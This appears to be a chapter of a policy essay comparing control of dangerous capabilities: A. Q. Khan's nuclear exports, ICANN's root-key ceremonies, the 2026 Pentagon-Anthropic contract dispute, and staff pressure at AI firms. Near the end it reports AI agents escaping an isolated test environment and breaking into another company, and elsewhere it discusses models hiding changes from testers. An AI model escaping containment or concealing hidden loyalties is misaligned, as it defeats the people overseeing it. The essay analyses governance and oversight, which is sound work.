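A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in Europe on centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for bombs, returned to Pakistan in 1976 to work for its atomic energy commission. He quarrelled with the commission's head, and in July 1976 Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave him a separate laboratory. Bhutto's successor, General Zia ul-Haq, named the laboratory after Khan in 1981. Governments gave Khan unusual freedom because he demanded it, his work was secret, and he got results faster than the commission.

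Khan's laboratory also had freedom over purchasing. Pakistan could not openly buy the equipment it needed, so the laboratory bought it through private middlemen. *Pakistan's Nuclear Programme and the AQ Khan Proliferation Network*, published by the Indian think tank FINS, traces Khan's exports to this autonomy over management and procurement. The explanation is convincing even from a rival country's analysts, because a network that can secretly bring centrifuge parts into a country can also send them out. Having two nuclear organisations gave the government an alternative to Khan's laboratory but no supervision of it, since the commission had no authority over him.

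Authority at the top was also unclear. Feroz Khan writes in *Pakistan Political Transitions and Nuclear Management* that power shifted between presidents and prime ministers, which let the army chief become the arbiter of security policy. Khan's *Eating Grass* (2012) reports that when the president and prime minister both resigned in July 1993, they handed responsibility for the nuclear programme to the army chief. Khan is a retired brigadier who, the Arms Control Association notes, helped set up the army-run body that now manages the programme. He knows the system well but has an interest in presenting it as orderly.

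### What the army knew

The basic facts about the exports are not in serious doubt. Khan's network dealt with Iran, North Korea and Libya, and approached Iraq. It traded centrifuge blueprints, centrifuge parts and weapon designs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* explains that earlier buyers had to collect components from separate dealers and assemble them, whereas Khan offered parts, advice and customer support together.

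Who approved the sales is disputed. The government's official account, in *End of AQ Network* (2009), is that past governments did not know the extent of Khan's activities. In 2004 Khan confessed on television and took the blame himself, but he later withdrew the confession and said in 2008 that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. He had an obvious motive to share the blame, and the army had one to leave it with him. Senior officers may have approved, ignored or been unaware of some sales, and their role may have differed from one customer to another.

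The official account is damaging even if it is true. According to it, officials knew of Khan's corruption but overlooked it because of his political stature and his contribution to national security. They knew enough to justify an inquiry but needed him too much to punish him, so the weak point in Feaver's calculation was punishment rather than detection. If officers did approve the exports, then a small group made foreign policy without telling the elected government, which is a different kind of failure.

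### Control after the tests, and after the exposure

Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998 made the programme public and showed how rudimentary its command system was. In February 2000 General Pervez Musharraf, who had taken power in a coup the previous October, announced a National Command Authority to make nuclear decisions. The Strategic Plans Division, a military organisation, became its secretariat. Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001.

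This did not end the trade. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. By then the network had manufacturers in other countries and no longer depended on Khan's position at the laboratory. In November, Pakistan acknowledged that it was investigating the laboratory's scientists over transfers to Iran, according to NTI's *Nuclear Watch Pakistan*. After Khan confessed, Musharraf pardoned him and confined him to his house. Parliament passed a stricter export-control law in 2004, and an act of 2010 gave the National Command Authority a statutory basis, with the prime minister as chair.

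Whether these reforms dispersed control depends on how much weight one gives to formal membership. Jaspal, in *Evolution of Pakistan N. Programme* (2022), regards the authority's composition as pluralist, and it does include civilian ministers. But military officers run the secretariat that informs those ministers, so the army probably has more authority than the membership suggests. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 moved control further towards the army by putting its chief over all the armed forces and reserving command of the nuclear forces for an army officer. The reforms made it harder for a scientist to act alone, but may have done so mainly by giving the army firmer control over the scientists.

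Autonomy did bring Pakistan quick results. Much of the burden fell on other countries, which had to deal with new nuclear programmes, and this may help explain why successive Pakistani governments tolerated that autonomy for so long.

### The key at the top of the internet

The *domain name system* turns the names of websites into the numerical addresses that computers use. A forged answer could send someone to a fake copy of a bank's site. To prevent this, many computers check digital signatures on the answers. Those signatures form a chain that ends in one key, the *root key signing key*. Someone who stole the key could use it to help pass off forged answers as genuine.

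An affiliate of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, operates the root key. The company Verisign maintains the list at the top of the naming system and signs it daily with a second key, which the root key authenticates. The root key exists only in special hardware at two American sites and in encrypted backups. Outsiders called *trusted community representatives* share control over its use. The current numbers come from two documents by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which ICANN runs: *Trusted Community Representatives* and *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025).

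| Group | Holders | Needed to act | What each person holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers for the Virginia site | 7 | 3 | A metal key to a deposit box containing a smart card |
| Officers for the California site | 7 | 3 | The same |
| Recovery share holders | 7 | 5 | A share of the key that unlocks the encrypted backups |

These 21 people come from 17 countries, including Chile and Zimbabwe, and there are 12 reserves. None may be directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Four of the 21 have served since 2010.

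ICANN normally holds a ceremony four times a year and streams it online. Two staff members open two safes, one holding the signing hardware and the other the deposit boxes. At least three officers then unlock their boxes and take out their smart cards, which activate the hardware. IANA's published policy sets the PIN for every card to 11223344. Participants check that the request from Verisign is the right one, and the hardware produces signatures for the next three months. Everything then goes back into the safes.

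The officers are therefore witnesses as much as key-holders. One of them explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that their presence is meant to build public trust. They have no say over which names the system contains. Recovery share holders rarely need to attend, but would be called on if all the signing hardware failed. They hold only shares, not the backups, so even all seven together could not use the root key without ICANN.

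### A broken lock and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. Three officers who had travelled there were able to stay while a locksmith drilled into the safe. One of them recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that the job was supposed to take hours but took two days. They held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February. The delay did no harm because the schedule had enough slack, but without a third willing officer ICANN would have had to reconvene later.

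The next ceremony, planned for 23 April in Virginia, was a harder test because Covid-19 had stopped most international travel. Three of the seven officers for that site lived in the United States, but only two could come on the planned date. If nobody used the key, the signatures would run out, and from July computers that checked them would stop finding websites. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options in this order: holding the normal ceremony, holding it with only US-based officers, holding it with staff alone, and asking operators worldwide to switch off their checks.

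ICANN moved the ceremony to California. Four officers sent their credentials to four surrogates in the Los Angeles area, as Davies reported in *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (2020). Seven people carried out the work on site while the officers followed it remotely. The team on site produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would need to meet again that year. The earlier threshold calculations assumed that holders become unavailable independently, but the pandemic kept people in many countries at home at the same time. Spreading the officers around the world had reduced the risk of collusion but increased the risk that many of them would be unavailable at once.

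Myasoedov (2020) had warned on a mailing list that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model. There is little sign that it did. IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the key without exceptions. But auditors check whether staff follow the written procedures, which an internal ICANN committee had changed seventeen days before the ceremony.

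The officers had cooperated, so ICANN never had to act against their wishes, though it might be able to. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes if the officers are unavailable and time is short. The rule of three out of seven is therefore good protection against a thief or a few dishonest employees, but the officers' main defence against ICANN's own management, or a government that took over the buildings, is that they could make it public. ICANN also chooses the officers, and both sites are in the United States.

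The routine burden of travel, secure buildings and slow changes is modest. ICANN and Verisign postponed the first replacement of the key by a year, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. They completed the second as planned on 11 October 2026, though some systems were reportedly affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

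### How far the root key resembles an AI model

The root key is used in public a few times a year for one narrow job, and witnesses can compare numbers to check that it was used only for that. But people use an AI model all day for purposes that nobody can list in advance. If a model received a million requests a day and three approvers each spent ten seconds on every request, one day's requests would take each approver about 116 days of nonstop work.

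The key also never has to leave its hardware in readable form. But a model has to run on many machines to serve many users, and the engineers who maintain those machines may be able to access it. The model's size gives some protection, because a very large file takes longer to steal than a key that fits in a few lines of text.

Threshold approval therefore suits only acts rare enough for several people to meet over each one, such as copying a model out of secure storage, publishing it, or changing whose orders a military version follows. Approving a release would be harder than the officers' task at a key ceremony, because approvers must judge whether the model is safe, whereas the officers confirm that staff have followed a script. The Cambridge board is a closer precedent for that judgement. Its successor's rules are a closer precedent for governing everyday use, since the city set conditions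 for whole classes of work and then inspected the laboratories.

With AI, the pressure to waive the rules would also be different. ICANN had a fixed date after which parts of the internet would fail, which justified holding a ceremony without officers in the room. Delaying an AI release breaks nothing by itself, although a war or a competitor's progress could make the release seem just as urgent.

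Mistakes with the root key are also easier to correct. If someone stole it, ICANN could replace it and tell the world to stop trusting the old one, though this would cause a good deal of disruption. Pakistan could dismiss Khan but could not recall the centrifuge designs he had sold. Similarly, a developer could not recall a model once it had been stolen.

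## AI today: the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A developer gives up most of its practical control over a model when it hands a copy to a military. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over whether a developer could keep some of that control by contract. The dispute is unusually well documented because the lawsuits that followed made many of their emails, threats and contract terms public.

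### From a contract to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

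Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these two bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy. In Feaver's terms, the company had almost no chance of detecting a breach unless someone working with the military reported it.

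In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then emailed each other draft contract language from December until early March.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, made the demand general policy. His memorandum required every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services to include an *"any lawful use" clause*, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the developer's own policy says. A supplier that wanted its own limits now had to ask for an exception to a rule, a weaker position than negotiating one contract on its merits.

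The quarrel worsened when an Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, and officials took the comment as a challenge. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, citing press reports that Anthropic filed in court. Lin found that the government's record did not show what the executive's concern was. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

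Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers and would never let a supplier hold a veto over it. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government if it did not accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflict, because the Pentagon would have no reason to compel Anthropic to supply Claude if it could easily do without it.

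Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The talks continued after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but no deal followed.

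| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes |
| 5 March | The Pentagon orders its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the president's order, Hegseth's order and one designation |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refuses to suspend the other designation |
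| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

### One refusal, two rulings

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently, and much of the legal dispute turned on a few words.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
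|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Who ruled | The trial court in California | The D.C. Circuit |
| Designation in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a rehearing request pending |

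The California case was largely about motive. To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. It argued that a company refusing the clause without a public statement would have posed the same risk.

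Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not believe this. The two bans had existed for years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic high-level clearances. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In their announcements, Trump and Hegseth also attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance". Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by trying to make a public example of a critic.

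Lin also found that the designation rested on a technical mistake. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But a deployed copy of Claude doesn't change, and Anthropic cannot access it. To alter the Pentagon's Claude, the company would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using. Officials gave Anthropic no chance to explain this before punishing it, which violated its right to due process. Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a risk.

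In court the government narrowed its argument to the concern that a future model might contain hidden changes that testers would miss. This concern is reasonable in principle, and such changes would resemble the hidden loyalties that Forethought describes. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The concern is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models, including those of the companies that replaced Anthropic.

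The other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went directly to the appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the statute, must also imply bad intent. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But the majority held that the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons, and that a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating how the model works, as National Law Review explains.

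The majority then asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It gave weight to Claude's refusal of some requests from government users and to the two sides' disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in the overseas operation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

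The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had acted against the company, but found no causal link between the two. It thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. It also thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling, notes that the court also cited urgency, since war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

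Henderson thought Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The two courts also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin considered the copy on the Pentagon's network, which the company cannot change, while Katsas considered training, where the company decides what the next copy will refuse. Both descriptions are accurate, but the majority's evidence of past refusals looks weak. In the incident the government cited most often, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

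Both readings of the statutes can be right, because the statutes are worded differently. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile, since they concern the same officials in the same few weeks. They may differ partly because Lin judged three actions together. A disagreement over one clause might explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it can't easily explain why the president banned Claude from civilian agencies, or why Hegseth forbade military contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit considered only the narrower exclusion, for which a contractual motive is more plausible.

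On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

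Meanwhile the exclusion applies, but its scope is uncertain. In October Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon had also suggested that contractors cannot use Claude on certain systems even for work outside a government contract, a restriction that may go beyond what the statute allows.

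### What replaced Claude

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon on the day of the break, according to a press report of an internal memo by Amodei that is part of the California court record. But replacing the systems that already ran on Claude took much longer.

The Pentagon missed its own deadline of about 1 September, set 180 days earlier in the removal order of 5 March. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The court fights may have slowed the change, although the California injunction expressly allowed the Pentagon to move to other suppliers.

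Maven, a military system supplied by the data company Palantir, was among the faster systems to switch from Claude. Michael said it had done so "months ago". Its users received newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Michael, they liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was responsible for the switch and was in a legal fight with Anthropic, so his account is weak evidence of how good the replacements are.

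An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less positive about AI at the Pentagon. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let users build AI agents or connect the models to their inboxes. A ministry with several excellent suppliers can still get little from them if its own networks are poor.

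Hegseth's memorandum requires the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so the new suppliers probably accepted it. OpenAI and the Pentagon had also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei told his staff that this was "safety theater", but he was criticising a rival that had just replaced his company, and his remark doesn't show what the layer can do.

If such a layer does block some uses, OpenAI could face the same treatment as Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, regardless of motive. If a company builds refusals into a military model and then falls out with a secretary of defence who thinks them dangerous, it could therefore be excluded too.

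Michael acknowledged that the Pentagon had been wrong, before the dispute, to be "solely reliant on one model". He wants it to use several models because the leading developer can change from month to month. The eight agreements the Pentagon signed in May 2026 fit that aim.

Much of the cost of switching fell on other companies. Government contractors had to find out where their products used Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Trade associations told the California court about terminated contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray". After the D.C. Circuit's decision, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objected that it left contractors with more uncertainty. (CCIA is a trade association for computer and communications companies.)

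The government also kept working with Anthropic. In April the company announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, after briefing senior officials at several agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump wrote that the government would "not do business with them again", Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials.

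### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The case for his view is serious. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of defence, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A company that forbids what the law permits is making public policy without answering to the public. Someone also has to interpret the company's limits, sometimes during an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. If he is right, Anthropic would have had a say in individual operations, even though it described its bans as general limits.

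The unpredictability of AI strengthens this position. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an essential supplier makes operations uncertain when it reserves control over lawful uses. A commander can plan more easily around a weapon with known limits than around one that might refuse an order for reasons decided elsewhere.

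These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to buy a product with conditions attached, but they do not justify cutting the supplier off from customers who accept them. Requiring uses to be "lawful" is also less of a safeguard than officials suggest, because in a classified programme the department that wants to use the model is usually also the first to decide whether the use is legal, and few outsiders can check its decision.

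Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He based his refusal on what Anthropic knew about its own product. In emails quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In his view, Anthropic was declining to sell something, as any seller may, and was not trying to stop the Pentagon from getting it elsewhere.

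The argument about weapons is technical, and better models could make it obsolete. Anthropic is well placed to make it, because developers usually know more than their customers about how a model fails. The argument about surveillance would still apply even if Claude worked perfectly, because it concerns what a government should be allowed to know about its citizens. Anthropic could fairly refuse to take part, but its technical expertise doesn't entitle its judgement on privacy to more weight than anyone else's.

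People who are glad that Anthropic refused might feel differently about a company that refused to help defend an ally, or that let one political party's officials do things it forbade the other's to do. The government's objection to unaccountable power would then seem much stronger to them, even though the company's legal position would be the same.

Some critics reject both positions, arguing that neither contracts nor companies can replace legislation or a government's own ability to judge and supervise AI. A contract binds only the parties that sign it. The Americans whom Anthropic's surveillance ban was meant to protect could not sue if the Pentagon broke it, and would probably never find out. The company could also have given up the ban at any time in return for a better deal. Instead, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier, which ended the ban. A statute would bind the Pentagon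 whichever model it used, and public employees with the skill to test models could judge for themselves whether Claude was fit for a weapon.

This position is the most convincing of the three on where limits should come from, and both sides' arguments support it. If existing law was not written for AI surveillance, as Amodei says, Congress can change it. If the Pentagon may do anything lawful with a model, a change in the law is the only outside limit left. The annual defence bill is an obvious place for such a change.

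Legislation is slow, and a majority in Congress may agree with the president. Secret uses of AI are also hard to police, so a law without inspectors might restrain the Pentagon little more than Anthropic's contract did. Until Congress acts, a supplier's conditions may be the only limits beyond existing law. Even people who would rather not rely on companies therefore have a reason to let them refuse certain uses.

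### Why being hard to replace was not enough

In the supplier model, a refusal does the buyer little harm if equally good suppliers are available. But by Michael's own account, the Pentagon relied on a single AI model in February 2026, and replacing it took more than six months. Anthropic should therefore have had considerable leverage, at least for a while, yet it couldn't keep either of its bans in place.

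The time needed to replace Claude gave Anthropic little leverage, mainly because Anthropic could not take Claude away. The Pentagon's copy kept running without the company's help, so the Pentagon could use it until a replacement was ready. Slow switching gives a supplier leverage only if it can withhold the product in the meantime. Suppose Claude is worth 10 a month to the Pentagon and replacing it takes six months. If the supplier can switch the model off, the Pentagon could lose as much as 60 in value over that time. If it can't, the Pentagon loses almost nothing, however long the replacement takes.

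Anthropic didn't try to withhold anything, and had offered to help with the transition. Refusing to help would have been hard, because Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A developer that runs a military model on its own servers would have more leverage, but officials would also have better reason to fear a shutdown during a war. The armed forces can largely remove this risk by insisting on running their own copies.

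Anthropic kept more leverage over models it had not yet delivered. A fixed copy does not improve, so a department that wants the best model must keep going back to its developer. This may explain why officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic so soon after calling the company a danger. The leverage lasts only while Anthropic's new models are clearly better than its rivals' at some task the government cares about.

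The government could threaten Anthropic with much more than the loss of its own business. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans could cut its revenue in 2026 alone by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much, because other companies would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. Even a company that could afford to lose the Pentagon's business might give in to a threat of that size.

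Anthropic did not give in, and the California court removed the most damaging part of the threat within a month. According to MeriTalk, the final ruling in August still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The court therefore protected the company's ability to refuse and stay in business, but not the limits it had refused to give up. The D.C. Circuit gave Anthropic no protection from the narrower exclusion. In its April order, it weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon buys vital AI during a war.

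Groups outside the government mostly took Anthropic's side. The D.C. Circuit opinion lists 15 briefs supporting the company and one supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included civil-liberties groups, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges and retired senior military officers. The dispute was not simply between soldiers and engineers, since these retired officers backed Anthropic and the Pentagon's decision-makers were civilians. None of the groups that filed briefs had a vote in the case, and the court's majority ruled against Anthropic.

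Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's policy widely known, and no court could undo that. In Feaver's terms, the refusal worked as a fire alarm. If Anthropic had quietly dropped its two bans, Congress and the public would have had much less reason to ask what "any lawful use" might include.

Other suppliers may now be less willing to raise concerns. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether, under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a logistics company could count as a supply-chain risk for refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. An AI developer's safest course is probably to ask for no limits. If several developers do this, the Pentagon will have many suppliers but none that restrains it, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether those companies agree with the policy or are afraid to object.

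## AI today: staff, executives and boards inside the AI companies

Engineers at an AI supplier have a better idea than outsiders of why the company accepts the Pentagon's terms, because they see what it builds and for whom. They can also threaten to leave. Since 2018, staff have made one company give up a military contract and another reinstate a chief executive its board had fired. Other staff protests have changed little.

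### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to have technology companies supply AI for finding targets and producing other battlefield intelligence. Google, its main industry partner, withdrew the next year after thousands of employees protested. Toh and Mullins recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that Palantir quickly took over the contract, and that Microsoft, Amazon and the image-recognition firm Clarifai also worked on the project. The project's most important product, the Maven Smart System, has since helped the military carry out strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Palantir owns the system, although taxpayers paid for its development.

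The protests ended Google's part in the work, which was what some employees wanted. Others had hoped to stop the military from using AI to find targets, but the Pentagon could still buy the work elsewhere, and it moved to a company whose staff were probably less likely to object.

The result at Google didn't last either. In 2025 the company dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking for limits on military AI. They wrote that the government's pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Singh describes the same uncertainty about one another among soldiers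 deciding whether to join a coup. Both companies still signed agreements to put their models on classified networks, Martin reported on 1 May in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026).

The letter may have affected the terms. OpenAI told The Intercept that its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. Outsiders can't check how the agreement enforces these limits, because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section before releasing the contract. The staff had a harder task than in 2018 because there were fewer of them, they were spread over two companies, and Anthropic had just shown that a supplier could lose far more than one contract by refusing.

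### How OpenAI's staff brought back Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Later reporting suggested that the directors thought he had misled them, for instance by making one director believe that another wanted to remove a third. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. They warned that they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

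The directors had the right to fire him, and no court or shareholder had overruled them. But if they had held out, they would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while its former staff did the same research at Microsoft, where they had no authority.

Employees at Google used their power to quit to restrain their executives. Employees at OpenAI used the same power to defeat the board, the only body that could dismiss their executives. Staff leverage is therefore not always a check on executives, because it can also protect an executive whom the staff want to keep.

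Employees can probably restore an ousted executive more easily than they can restrain a sitting one. Suppose an employee who signs a protest letter gains 5 if the protest succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, because the company punishes the signers. She signs only if she thinks the chance of success is above 80%. If another company guarantees her a similar job, she might lose only 2 if the protest fails, and a 29% chance of success is enough. A popular executive can help to arrange such offers and reward his supporters if he wins. Employees who oppose an executive usually lack that help, and he can fire them.

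Several of OpenAI's safety staff apparently did not sign the 2023 letter, including Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling very advanced AI. Leike did, however, call on the board to resign. By May 2024 he and seven others known for their concern about safety had left, two of them reportedly fired for alleged leaks. Leike complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Another of the eight, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up equity so that he could criticise the company.

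OpenAI closed Leike's team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the criticism by promising to keep raising the standard of safety work and to delay releases if necessary. The eight departures over several months had less effect than the earlier threat by nearly all employees to leave at once, which had led to the board's replacement. The departures also left fewer critics inside the company for the next dispute.

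### A letter that the executives signed too

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. A week later, employees of several frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The newsletter writer Zvi reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

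*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list from the first day, with 1,134 signatories. Nearly a quarter of them (267) were anonymous, which suggests that some feared consequences even for a mild request. The total later reached 1,386. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Jasmine Wang, who signed while working at OpenAI, guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier-lab employees.

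The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so staff were not confronting their bosses. The signatories did not threaten to leave. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes disagreements among them. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to responding in a panic during a crisis.

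Staff at one company could not have achieved much by threatening to quit over the pace of research. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and engineers who resign may end up working for one of them. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the developer Thinking Machines, thought the letter's value was in creating "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Each company would then know that people at the others were willing to slow down, and that they knew its own people were willing too.

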